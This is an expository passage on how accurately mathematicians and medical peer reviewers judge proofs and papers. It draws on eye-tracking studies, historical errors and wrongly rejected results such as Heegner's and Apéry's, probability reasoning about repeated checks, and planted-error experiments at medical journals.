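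Students who review each other's work seem to miss errors much more often than they raise false alarms. van Bommel (2018), in *Mathematical Proofs 101*, describes a course in which students reviewed 105 first drafts of proofs, about half of them correct. They passed 38% of the incorrect drafts as correct, while only two reviews of correct drafts contained suggestions that would have introduced an error. The course's teachers suspected that students were used to seeing correct proofs and had little practice at criticising proofs.

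### How the mathematicians read

The mathematicians at Loughborough took about as long as the undergraduates, roughly two minutes per proof. They spent 45% of that time on formulas, compared with 55% for the undergraduates, and moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another. In Proof 6, the mathematicians' eyes moved back and forth much more at steps that needed a reason than at steps that didn't, and this difference was smaller for undergraduates.

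Mathematicians often say that they read a proof quickly for the overall idea before they check the details, and a gut judgment could naturally form during that first reading. But the mathematicians whose eye movements were tracked first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time, which is late for someone who starts with a quick overview. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements didn't match. This is a reason to be cautious about lists of cues like Aaronson's, which also depend on experts describing their own habits.

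Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the recordings and concluded that the mathematicians did often skim. They argued that a first reading that takes only half the total time leaves plenty of time for a second, more careful one. Inglis and Alcock disagreed. They later recorded mathematicians reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming (*Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, 2018). The instructions may not matter much. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between reading a proof to check it and reading it to understand it.

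Eye movements can't show when a reader begins to think a proof is wrong. Someone reading line by line may already strongly suspect an error by line three. To measure when suspicion begins, researchers would have to interrupt people partway through and ask for a verdict.

### Was the calculus proof wrong or just incomplete?

The mathematicians split evenly on Proof 5, so the researchers ran a much larger study of an argument for the same theorem. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether the argument was valid and again found substantial disagreement.

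The theorem is that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Students learn that the integral of x^k is x^(k+1)/(k+1) + c, but this formula fails for k = −1, which is the case of 1/x, because it would require dividing by zero. The version in the 2012 experiment gets around this by choosing the constant so that the integral becomes

(x^(k+1) − 1)/(k+1)

and then letting k approach −1. This does approach ln x. For x = 2 and k = −0.99 it is about 0.696, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The proof concludes that the integral of 1/x must be ln x + c.

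The conclusion is true, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. This equality holds here for positive x, but it can fail for other functions. The proof also uses "properties of e" without saying how e and the logarithm are defined, which matters because some textbooks define the logarithm as this integral. One step treats a quantity as fixed when it changes with k. A competent reader can repair all of this with standard results. Whether the proof is valid as written depends on how much the reader thinks an author may leave for others to repair.

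Inglis and Alcock had suggested two explanations for the even split. Some mathematicians might have overlooked a problem that others saw, in which case they should quickly agree once someone points it out. Or both groups might have seen the same text clearly but held it to different standards. The 2013 study tested this by presenting an objection raised by other mathematicians to people who had accepted the proof. Most did not change their verdict.

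This suggests that mathematicians apply different standards, though people also defend a verdict simply because they have already given it. Aberdein's *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) quotes the philosopher Robert Fogelin's warning that a dispute can be impossible to resolve only because one side is "dense or pig-headed". A clash of principles, by contrast, can persist even when both sides are reasoning well.

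Two other findings make it unlikely that stubbornness explains the whole dispute. Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians, which would make sense if the two fields expect different amounts of detail. Applied mathematicians might also miss more errors, but then the objection should have persuaded them. And in the 2012 experiment, mathematicians who had doubts about Proof 5 did not say that it failed. One said "I bet it works", and another called it "probably valid" but worried about assumptions "hidden under the hood".

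So the dispute was mostly about the standard of proof. The 109 mathematicians can't be scored for accuracy, because there is no agreed answer to score them against. For the same reason, a referee who flags a paper may mean "this is false" or "I would want to see more", and an editor learns much more by asking which.

This kind of disagreement seems limited to particular proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might see them differently. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. False alarms are therefore probably rare when a correct proof is also written in the usual way, and the 30% for Proof 2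 may be due more to clumsy student writing than to how mathematicians judge proofs in general.

### Confidence

In the 2013 study, the mathematicians who called the proof invalid were more confident than those who called it valid. Neither side was clearly right, so this doesn't show that rejections are more accurate. One would expect the difference in confidence anyway, because a reader who finds one bad step can stop and feel sure the proof is invalid, while a reader who accepts the proof has to trust every step, including the ones they read quickly.

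If that explanation is right, the extra confidence comes from having a specific objection, which a gut judgment lacks by definition. Nobody has shown that mathematicians are also more confident when they reject a proof without a specific objection.

Confidence ratings may also vary more between people than between proofs. In a 2009 experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, 180 mathematicians read an argument, short of a proof, that a million 7s in a row appear somewhere in the digits of π, and rated its persuasiveness from 0 to 100. Five gave it 100 and 23 gave it 0. Persuasiveness isn't quite the same as probability, but an editor comparing one referee's "90% sure" with another's "60% sure" faces a similar problem. To interpret these ratings, the editor would need each referee's past ratings and outcomes, which journals don't collect.

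### What mathematicians check in published work

The mathematicians who judged Proofs 1 to 6 read short texts and knew their task was to judge validity. Research papers are longer, and mathematicians often read them for other reasons. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful mathematicians. One said that she could not use a theorem until she had followed the proof, even if someone she respected immensely believed it. Others took the opposite view. One said, "If it's in a journal, then I assume it is [correct]."

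To see how common each attitude is, the same two researchers surveyed 118 mathematicians at top American departments for a follow-up with the same main title, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). Weber and colleagues report the answers:

- 72% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because an academic journal published it.
- 83% agreed that, when reading a proof in a respected journal, it is not uncommon for them to be very confident in it because they trust the author.
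- 74% said that they sometimes read a published proof to understand it better, without checking whether it is correct.

Referees are supposed to be more careful, and to some extent they are. In a separate survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trust its author, and 41% disagreed. Their answers don't show how often this happens or whether they still read every line, but a substantial minority of referees seem to read a trusted author's proof less critically.

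In a 2009 experiment, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed 190 mathematicians an argument and told half of them that it came from a textbook by the well-known mathematician J. E. Littlewood. That group rated it 17 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. The argument wasn't a proof, though, and the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with actual proofs. They suspected that those proofs were so simple that readers didn't need to rely on the author's name.

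A referee who checks every line of a new paper still has to decide what to do about the results it cites. In a 2010 paper quoted by Weber and colleagues, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove say they know a substantial number of mathematicians who want to understand every proof their own work depends on. Many others use published results as "black boxes". If one of those results is wrong, a paper that relies on it can still be correct in every line its referee reads.

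### Errors that stood for years

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

Kempe removed a country with at most five neighbours, which every map has, coloured the rest, and then put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by following a chain of countries in two alternating colours and swapping the two colours along it. This works when the country has four neighbours. With five, he sometimes needed two swaps at once. Each swap is valid alone, but Heawood drew a map on which the two swaps interfere.

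A reader looking for the cues in Aaronson's lists would have found little to object to. The method was new, and powerful enough that Heawood used it to prove that five colours always suffice. The theorem was also true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 with the help of a computer. The mistake was in one case near the end of an otherwise good argument, and finding it meant checking whether two steps that were each valid alone could be combined.

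In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described an error in one of his papers from the early 1990s. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none noticed that a key lemma was false as stated. Voevodsky discovered this in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough.

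Voevodsky's other error was in work with Mikhail Kapranov from around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued in a paper that their main result could not be true, but he could not say where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky kept believing the result until 2013.

Simpson had worked out a counterexample, which is much more than a gut judgment. But until someone located the error, nobody could be sure whether it was in the original proof or in the counterexample. According to Voevodsky, other researchers stopped using the result but did not challenge its authors. The counterexample was set aside for fifteen years, so a referee who only feels that something is wrong can't expect to persuade a confident author.

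Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. Such arguments are also the least likely to feel wrong to a reader.

### How many published proofs are wrong?

Long proofs are likely to contain mistakes even if each step is very reliable. If every step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an undetected error, a proof with 100 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a proof with 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups would take more than 10,000 pages to write out in full. Michael Aschbacher, who worked on it, considers it practically certain that those pages contain undetected errors, but he also considers the theorem proved. He evidently expects the errors to be repairable.

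Estimates of how often ordinary mathematics papers contain errors are poor. Weber and colleagues cite a 1972 estimate by Davis that half of published proofs contain errors. They also cite a 2013 study by Grcar, who counted published corrections and found that mathematics papers were not significantly less likely to have one than papers in other fields. A correction appears only if somebody finds the error and the author or journal publishes a correction, so the count depends as much on habits of finding and correcting errors as on the number of errors.

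How often such a judgment is correct depends heavily on what counts as an error. If Davis was right, a reader with no skill could say "there's a mistake in here somewhere" about every published proof and be correct half the time. The same reader would be correct far less often if they said that every theorem was false or that no proof could be fixed.

Formalisation, which means rewriting proofs in a language such as Lean, could give a much better estimate of the error rate in published proofs. It has already exposed mistakes in published papers. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a 2013 proof by Vladimir Shchur while formalising it, and the two repaired the proof together. But people usually choose to formalise results that are famous or that they need, so the errors they find don't give a rate for mathematics as a whole. Estimating that rate would require formalising a random sample of papers,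 which nobody seems to have done.

Even then, counting the proofs that fail the checker would not be enough to measure the error rate. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, points out that a rejected formal version doesn't show that the theorem is false or that the original proof was wrong, because the mistake may have entered during the rewriting. A flawed proof can also become a correct formal one, since whoever rewrites it will probably notice the flaw and fix it. The people formalising the proofs would have to record every change they made to the argument and say whether the published proof was valid without it.

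## Correct results that experts thought were wrong

Experts have also rejected correct results, sometimes for years. Like the famous successes, these cases can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they show why correct work looked wrong and what changed people's minds.

A reader may doubt a result because the argument looks unreliable or because the conclusion seems false. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes a related distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* between invalidating an argument, which means showing that one of its steps or premises fails, and countering it, which means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Simpson's counterexample countered Voevodsky and Kapranov's proof but did not show where it failed.

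Someone who disbelieves a conclusion only because of a prior belief is in a weaker position than Simpson, who had a counterexample. The doubt can still be reasonable, because a proof of something false must contain a mistake. *One Man's Modus Ponens* defends this way of reasoning but warns that it can become "a license for fanaticism", since no argument will persuade a reader who is sufficiently sure the conclusion is false.

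### Doubts about the argument

Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but number systems that include the square root of a negative number can lose this property. With √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Nine such systems were known to keep the property, and Gauss had conjectured in 1801 that his list was complete. By 1934 mathematicians had proved that at most one more existed. Kurt Heegner claimed to rule out this tenth system in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (Heegner, 1952).

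Mathematicians expected the conclusion, so their doubts were about the argument. Heegner was 58, had worked for years in electronics, and remained an outsider in mathematics. The paper was terse and used outdated terms. Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed it in 1954, found the proofs incomprehensible in several places. In a 2011 review of the paper, S. J. Patterson says that neither of the original reviewers made much effort to follow the details.

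Mathematicians later commonly said the error was that Heegner's proof relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, calls this "absolutely false" because Heegner used the conjecture only in unrelated parts of the paper. An objection that names a specific error can therefore also be a false alarm if nobody checks it. Mathematicians at a 1963 conference in Boulder reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. Stark, who had just come across the paper while writing a doctoral thesis, calls their verdict fortunate for him, "if not for mathematics".

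The doubt lasted about fifteen years, until after Stark found another proof of the theorem in 1966, which made people want to read Heegner's. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, recalls first seeing the paper that year, after hearing that it was wrong. To check it, he had to work through Weber's textbook with poor German, but by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner, who had died in 1965, was right.

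Patterson thinks some of the scepticism was justified. Nobody before Heegner had settled an open question by relying so heavily on complex multiplication, a theory whose published accounts contained mistakes. Mathematicians could confirm the theory's earlier applications by other means. These were good reasons to check the proof before relying on it, but they didn't show that it was wrong. Patterson also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have made more effort for an established colleague.

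The doubts about Roger Apéry's proof lasted only about two months, although the first reaction was much more hostile. In June 1978, at a conference in Marseille, the 61-year-old Apéry announced a proof that ζ(3) is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. This number is the sum

1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + …

According to Quanta Magazine's *Rational or Not?*, mathematicians usually expect a number like ζ(3) to be irrational unless there is a compelling reason for it not to be. So they had little reason to doubt Apéry's conclusion that ζ(3) is irrational. But Apéry had a reputation as a provocateur, and many in the audience assumed his lecture was a hoax. They laughed and threw paper aeroplanes. When asked where his formulas came from, he said they grew in his garden. Van der Poorten (2004), in *A Proof that Euler Missed*, says the lecture turned general scepticism into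 "rank disbelief".

The audience also had a mathematical reason for suspicion, which Batut and Mendes France describe in *A propos de l'irrationalité de Σ 1/n³* (1980). Apéry began with a formula that writes 1/x as an infinite sum of fractions and is valid when a remainder shrinks to zero. The denominators are products of the factors x + a₁, x + a₂ and so on. Apéry put x = n² and aₖ = −k², which makes the n-th factor n² − n², or zero, so every term of the sum from that point on divides by zero. In *Les mathématiques existent, mais peut-on les rencontrer?*, Nordon and Rousseau repeat a story about a mathematician who left the lecture saying that this was no way to do mathematics.

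Yet the formula that Apéry reached is exact:

ζ(3) = 5/2 × (1/(1³ × 2) − 1/(2³ × 6) + 1/(3³ × 20) − 1/(4³ × 70) + …)

The numbers 2, 6, 20 and 70 are the middle entries in alternate rows of Pascal's triangle. The presentation divided by zero in deriving the formula, and a referee would have been right to object. But the mistake was easy to repair by stopping each sum just before the term that divides by zero and keeping track of the remainder.

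The formula was also easy to test. Its first four terms give 1.20199, and ζ(3) is about 1.20206. According to Scientific American's *Mysterious Constant That Makes Mathematicians Despair*, someone in the room checked the equation on a calculator, and the audience began to pay attention again. In *A passion for numbers* (2019), Beukers, who attended as a doctoral student and left undecided, credits Henri Cohen with noticing that some formulas on the blackboard looked checkable.

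That test supported one formula, but proving irrationality took much more. Different fractions with small denominators can't be very close together. For example, two different fractions with denominators 7 and 100 must be at least 1/700 apart. So if fractions approach a number quickly enough compared with the size of their denominators, the number must be irrational. Apéry had built such a sequence for ζ(3). It starts with 6/5, and its third member, 62531/(36 × 1445), matches ζ(3) to eight decimal places. Cohen, van der Poorten and Don Zagier filled in the missing steps, and Cohen presented the completed proof at a later conference.

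Apéry's proof used centuries-old methods, so they would also have looked too weak for the problem, which is the sign of error Aaronson finds most decisive.

### Doubts about the conclusion

When Louis de Branges announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture in 1984, some experts had reason to doubt both the argument and the conclusion. The conjecture, from 1916, concerns functions

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

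that never send two different points of a disc of radius 1 to the same place. Here z is a complex number, which can be pictured as a point in the plane. Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Before 1984 mathematicians had proved this only as far as the sixth coefficient.

ThatsMaths' *De Branges’s Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) says that people did not believe de Branges at first because some results he had announced earlier were wrong. Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984) mentions several earlier false proofs of the conjecture, including one announced in a Soviet journal, and says that people generally expected to find a subtle error in de Branges's proof.

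De Branges (1985), in *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, says that people had generally doubted the conjecture for odd-numbered coefficients from the nineteenth onwards. Zorn (1986), in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*, gives reasons why the conjecture seemed plausible. The function whose coefficients are exactly 2, 3, 4 and so on spreads the disc over the whole plane except for one slit, leaving no room for a larger image. Zorn warns, however, that such informal evidence is misleadingly easy to find.

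In February 1984 de Branges's colleague Walter Gautschi used a computer to test the inequalities that the proof still needed, up to the thirtieth coefficient. The test covered several of the coefficients for which people had doubted the conjecture, so de Branges found it encouraging. A computer could test only finitely many cases, but Richard Askey and George Gasper had already proved the general inequality in 1976 for other purposes.

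A seminar in Leningrad met five times in April and May to check the argument. One member, E. G. Emel'ianov, had prepared by studying an earlier paper by de Branges, and found a version of the proof that didn't need the original's background in functional analysis. The seminar confirmed the proof in mid-May, less than three months after de Branges had completed it. Two other mathematicians, FitzGerald and Pommerenke, circulated another version in July and August. De Branges credits their version with helping the proof win general acceptance.

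In 2004, de Branges posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The London Review of Books article *The Strange Case of Louis de Branges* found no evidence at the time that any mathematician had read it, despite his earlier success.

The solution to the Monty Hall problem is so short that it contains almost no argument to distrust. In September 1990 a reader asked Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade* magazine, about a game with a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat and lets the player switch. Vos Savant said that switching wins two times out of three.

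Switching loses the 100 games out of 300 in which the first choice is right. It wins the other 200, because the car is then behind the only other closed door.

Vos Savant received about 10,000 letters, nearly 1,000 of them from people with PhDs. By her count, 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. Most of the critics she read insisted that two closed doors must mean even chances. Her answer depends on the host always showing a goat and offering a switch. The published question did not state this rule, but vos Savant said that nearly all her critics had understood the game that way.

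These percentages show that an argument anyone can follow may not persuade people who feel strongly that its conclusion is false. They are not error rates for academics, since people who agreed with the answer had less reason to write, and most of the academics were presumably not experts in probability. Vos Savant then asked schools to play the game and record the results. In July 1991, ten months after the first column, she reported that nearly everyone who had tried it by hand now agreed with her. Among letter writers who hadn't tried it, agreement had risen from 8% to 56% in the general public and from 35% to 71% at universities.

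### When a trusted conjecture is false

Mathematicians often have strong beliefs about unproved statements. Gowers (2023) describes them as extremely confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true and "quietly confident" of the Riemann hypothesis. A disproof of a trusted conjecture will therefore look wrong before anyone reads it. A reader who is 95% sure that a conjecture is true can't consistently give a claimed disproof more than a 5% chance of being right. The same belief may make them too lenient towards a faulty proof of the conjecture.

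In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid can give many more if the unit is chosen well. If the unit is five grid steps, each point away from the edge has twelve others at that distance, because 3² + 4² = 5², so a large grid has about 6n pairs. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

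An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Erdős, at least, had expected the conjecture to be true. His expectation would have been a respectable reason to suspect the disproof, but it was wrong.

The Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing belief that turned out to be false, concerns maps that move each point of a space by applying polynomials to its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

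Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A reader can verify a counterexample of this kind without trusting whoever found it, by multiplying out the Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is constant, then substituting two different points to confirm that the map sends them to the same place.

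Tao's other observation suggests that brute-force searches were likely to miss a counterexample even if one existed. If so, their failure to find one was weak evidence that the conjecture was true.

Conflict with a conjecture is a much less reliable sign that a result is wrong than conflict with a theorem. Aaronson rejected claimed quantum algorithms because they were faster than a limit he had proved, but someone who rejects a disproof because it contradicts a conjecture is relying only on the reasons for believing the conjecture.

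### How far a check should move a sceptic

Suppose an expert gives claims of a certain type a 5% chance of being correct, and that of 2,000 such claims, 100 are correct and 1,900 are wrong. If 99% of the correct claims and 10% of the wrong ones pass a check, then 99 correct claims and 190 wrong ones pass. A claim that passes therefore has a 99 in 289, or 34%, chance of being correct. The expert should take it much more seriously than before but still think it is probably wrong.

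If a second check has the same pass rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 98 correct claims and 19 wrong ones will pass both, so a claim that passes both has an 84% chance of being correct. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 (99/10). A claim that fails the first check has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being correct.

The calculation changes if wrong claims that get past one check tend to get past the other.

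| Wrong claims that pass the second check after passing the first | Chance that a claim is correct after both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent checks) | 84% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 34% |

A second check adds nothing if it would miss all the same errors as the first. Two referees trained in the same methods who read the same text may miss nearly the same errors, as the seminar groups who read Voevodsky's paper probably did. Emel'ianov's version of de Branges's proof was better evidence that the result was correct than another reading of the original would have been, because it avoided much of the machinery that could have hidden a mistake.

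The starting belief also matters. An expert who gives the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance should raise that to only 9% after two independent passes. But a single check can overcome even this much doubt if wrong claims almost never pass it. If only 1 wrong claim in 10,000 passes, one pass raises a 5% chance to 99.8% and a 1 in 1,000 chance to 91%. Such checks include multiplying out the determinant of a proposed Jacobian counterexample and comparing the map's values at two points, or running a proof through Lean, provided that the formal statement matches the claim.

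People who doubt a result can all miss the same thing too. If the mathematicians who said that Heegner relied on Weber's conjecture got the objection from one another, their agreement was no stronger evidence than the judgment of whoever raised it first.

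## Peer reviewers and planted errors

The critics of Heegner and Apéry raised false alarms. Reviewers also miss real mistakes, and researchers can measure how often only if they already know what the mistakes are. Teams at two medical journals therefore inserted errors into papers and sent the papers to their regular reviewers.

These experiments did not measure gut judgments directly. Reviewers read at their own pace, wrote a report and usually recommended publication, revision or rejection. Their reports show which errors they found. The recommendation is closer to a gut judgment, since a reviewer can advise rejection without being able to name a mistake, but it also depends on the mistakes the reviewer found.

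### Three experiments

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. On average, the reviewers named about a third of the major errors. About 68% of them did not realise that the results did not support the paper's conclusions.

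In the same year, Godlee et al. reported an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Christopher Martyn, who worked on the study, retells it as a conversation with Socrates in *Peer Review*. In his account, a few reviewers named four or five weaknesses, more named one or two, and "quite a lot" named none.

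Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger experiment, also at the *BMJ*, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They took three published trials of different ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. All the reviewers received the first paper. Then one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package and a third had no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third paper about six months after that.

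Schroter, Black and colleagues reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that the reviewers named an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They did worse on the minor errors, averaging between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, according to Houghton's *Keep calm and carry on* (2022).

### Which errors reviewers notice

In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial is supposed to assign treatments by chance. If doctors can influence the assignment, they may put healthier patients in one group, and nobody can then separate the effect of the treatment from the difference between the patients. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. Spotting those presumably requires knowledge of other research, while a reader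 can spot a bad randomisation procedure from the methods section alone.

Reviewers also find more errors in a paper when its result is less welcome. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publishing it.

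Since the methods were identical, reviewers of the positive version missed errors they were capable of finding. A first impression may determine how hard a reviewer looks for errors. If so, a long list of errors can be a result of an early gut judgment as well as a reason for the final verdict, and it is hard to tell from a finished report whether the judgment or the errors came first.

### Rejecting a paper without naming most of its faults

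Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict on all three of their papers. Most reviewers reached it despite missing most of the errors.

| Paper | Group of reviewers | Major errors named (of 9) | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewed only this paper | 2.11 | 58% |
| 1 | Went on to review at least one more | 2.67 | 70% |
| 2 | No training | 2.13 | 76% |
| 2 | Workshop | 2.96 | 84% |
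| 2 | Self-taught package | 3.14 | 92% |
| 3 | No training | 2.71 | 74% |
| 3 | Self-taught package | 3.37 | 91% |

So the reviewers' overall verdicts were much better than their lists of faults. One serious error can be enough to reject a paper, and nine errors give a reviewer nine chances to find one. This explains the gap more simply than supposing the reviewers sensed more than they could name. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all nine is 0.71⁹, or about 5%. Such a reviewer could correctly reject about 95% of these papers without any gut sense that they were wrong.

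Houghton reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The standard deviation would be about 1.4 if the reviewers were equally able. With so much variation, perhaps one reviewer in eight named no major error in the first paper. At least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting that paper, and everyone who found nothing could have been in that group. Detecting gut judgments would require the rejection rate among reviewers who named no errors, which can't be calculated from group averages.

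More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had named biased randomisation as an error, compared with less than 40% of the rest. If 75 out of 100 reviewers recommended rejection, and the two shares were exactly 60% and 40%, then 45 of the 75 would have named the error, and so would 10 of the other 25. Of the 45 reviewers who missed it, 30 would still have recommended rejection.

On these rounded figures, two thirds of the reviewers who missed the biased randomisation, the most commonly noticed flaw, reached the right verdict, compared with 82% of those who noticed it. The actual shares were further apart than 60% and 40%, so the true difference was probably somewhat larger. Reviewers who missed this flaw may have rejected the paper because they found another error.

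Baxt's reviewers show the same mixture. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 chose rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. Those who chose rejection had named 39% of the major errors, those who chose revision 30%, and those who chose acceptance 17%. One would expect this pattern if reviewers based their recommendations on the errors they had named.

But about 138 of the 203 reviewers did not realise that the conclusions were unsupported. Since 117 recommended rejection, at least 52 must have done so without noticing arguably the most important fault in the paper. Their reasons could have been a different error, a general impression or a lack of interest in the topic.

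### Verdicts that changed when the list of errors did not

Godlee and colleagues removed the authors' names and affiliations from some copies of their paper. This didn't change how many weaknesses the reviewers commented on, but it roughly halved the odds that they would recommend rejection. For example, if half of the reviewers who knew the authors' identities had recommended rejection, a third of the others would have. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no effect, so the evidence for an effect on rejection is fairly weak.

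If the effect is real, the names made reviewers harsher and therefore more often right, since the paper was flawed. But the researchers added these weaknesses after the paper was finished, so the names could not have been evidence of them. A reviewer could therefore reach the correct verdict for reasons unrelated to the paper's flaws.

Training also affected reviewers' verdicts differently from their lists of errors. The self-taught group's small advantage in naming errors was no longer statistically significant by the third paper. But 91% of that group still recommended rejecting it, compared with 74% of the untrained group, almost the same difference as on the second paper.

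The package may have helped reviewers recognise a bad trial even when they could not name more of its faults, or it may have made them stricter with every paper. These explanations have opposite implications for an editor, because stricter reviewers would also reject more sound work. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

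### Nobody tested the reviewers on sound papers

All three experiments used only flawed papers, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate. A reviewer who recommended rejecting everything would have scored 100%.

Both *BMJ* teams had the original version of each paper and could have sent it to some of the reviewers. The share who recommended rejecting the original would have given a false-alarm rate, but only a rough one, because published papers have errors of their own and reviewers may reject a correct paper they find dull.

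The rejection rate for ordinary submissions is a crude substitute for the rate for sound papers. At one American general medical journal, 28% of reviews written between 2004 and 2008 recommended rejection. If the *BMJ*'s untrained reviewers had rejected sound papers at that rate, their 76% rejection rate for Schroter's second paper would give a likelihood ratio of 2.7, almost the same as for the Spanish doctors' alarm. The true ratio could easily be higher, because some of the ordinary submissions deserved rejection, so the rate for sound papers alone would probably be lower. It could also be lower, since the two journals may have used different standards.

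Even a good estimate for these papers would not apply to most wrong results, because few wrong results have nine serious errors. A reviewer with a 29% chance of noticing each error will catch a paper with one fatal mistake only 29% of the time, unless something else about the paper prompts a rejection. The experiments are therefore very little help in predicting how reviewers would handle a paper like Kempe's, which has a single bad case. To find out, researchers would have to plant one error per paper, include unaltered papers, and ask reviewers for a verdict before and after they search for mistakes.

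### Did the experiments underestimate the reviewers?

A short list of errors doesn't always mean that the reviewer noticed little. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers sent a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, and she didn't know it was a test. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable and listing three "fatal flaws". She offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked for one. She would have scored at most three out of eight on the researchers' count, even though her verdict was right.

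Greenhalgh was sure many other reviewers had done the same. Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, they hadn't. He also rejected her complaint that the journal treated reviewing as a technical search for mistakes, because some of the planted errors concerned the interpretation of results.

Schroter and colleagues accepted that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But the reviewers who recommended rejection named more errors than the others did, both in Schroter's experiment and in Baxt's. If stopping early were the main reason for the short lists, they should have named the fewest. Stopping early may explain why a reviewer like Greenhalgh named three errors instead of six, but it can't explain why the reviewers who were willing to publish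 named even fewer.

Another objection is that planted errors differ from natural ones. *BMJ* reviewers would not normally receive papers as bad as Schroter's, and some discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers took publication as a sign that the work must be good. Others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the naturally occurring reporting deficiencies. That is slightly worse than the results for planted major errors, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a reporting deficiency is usually missing information rather than a mistake.

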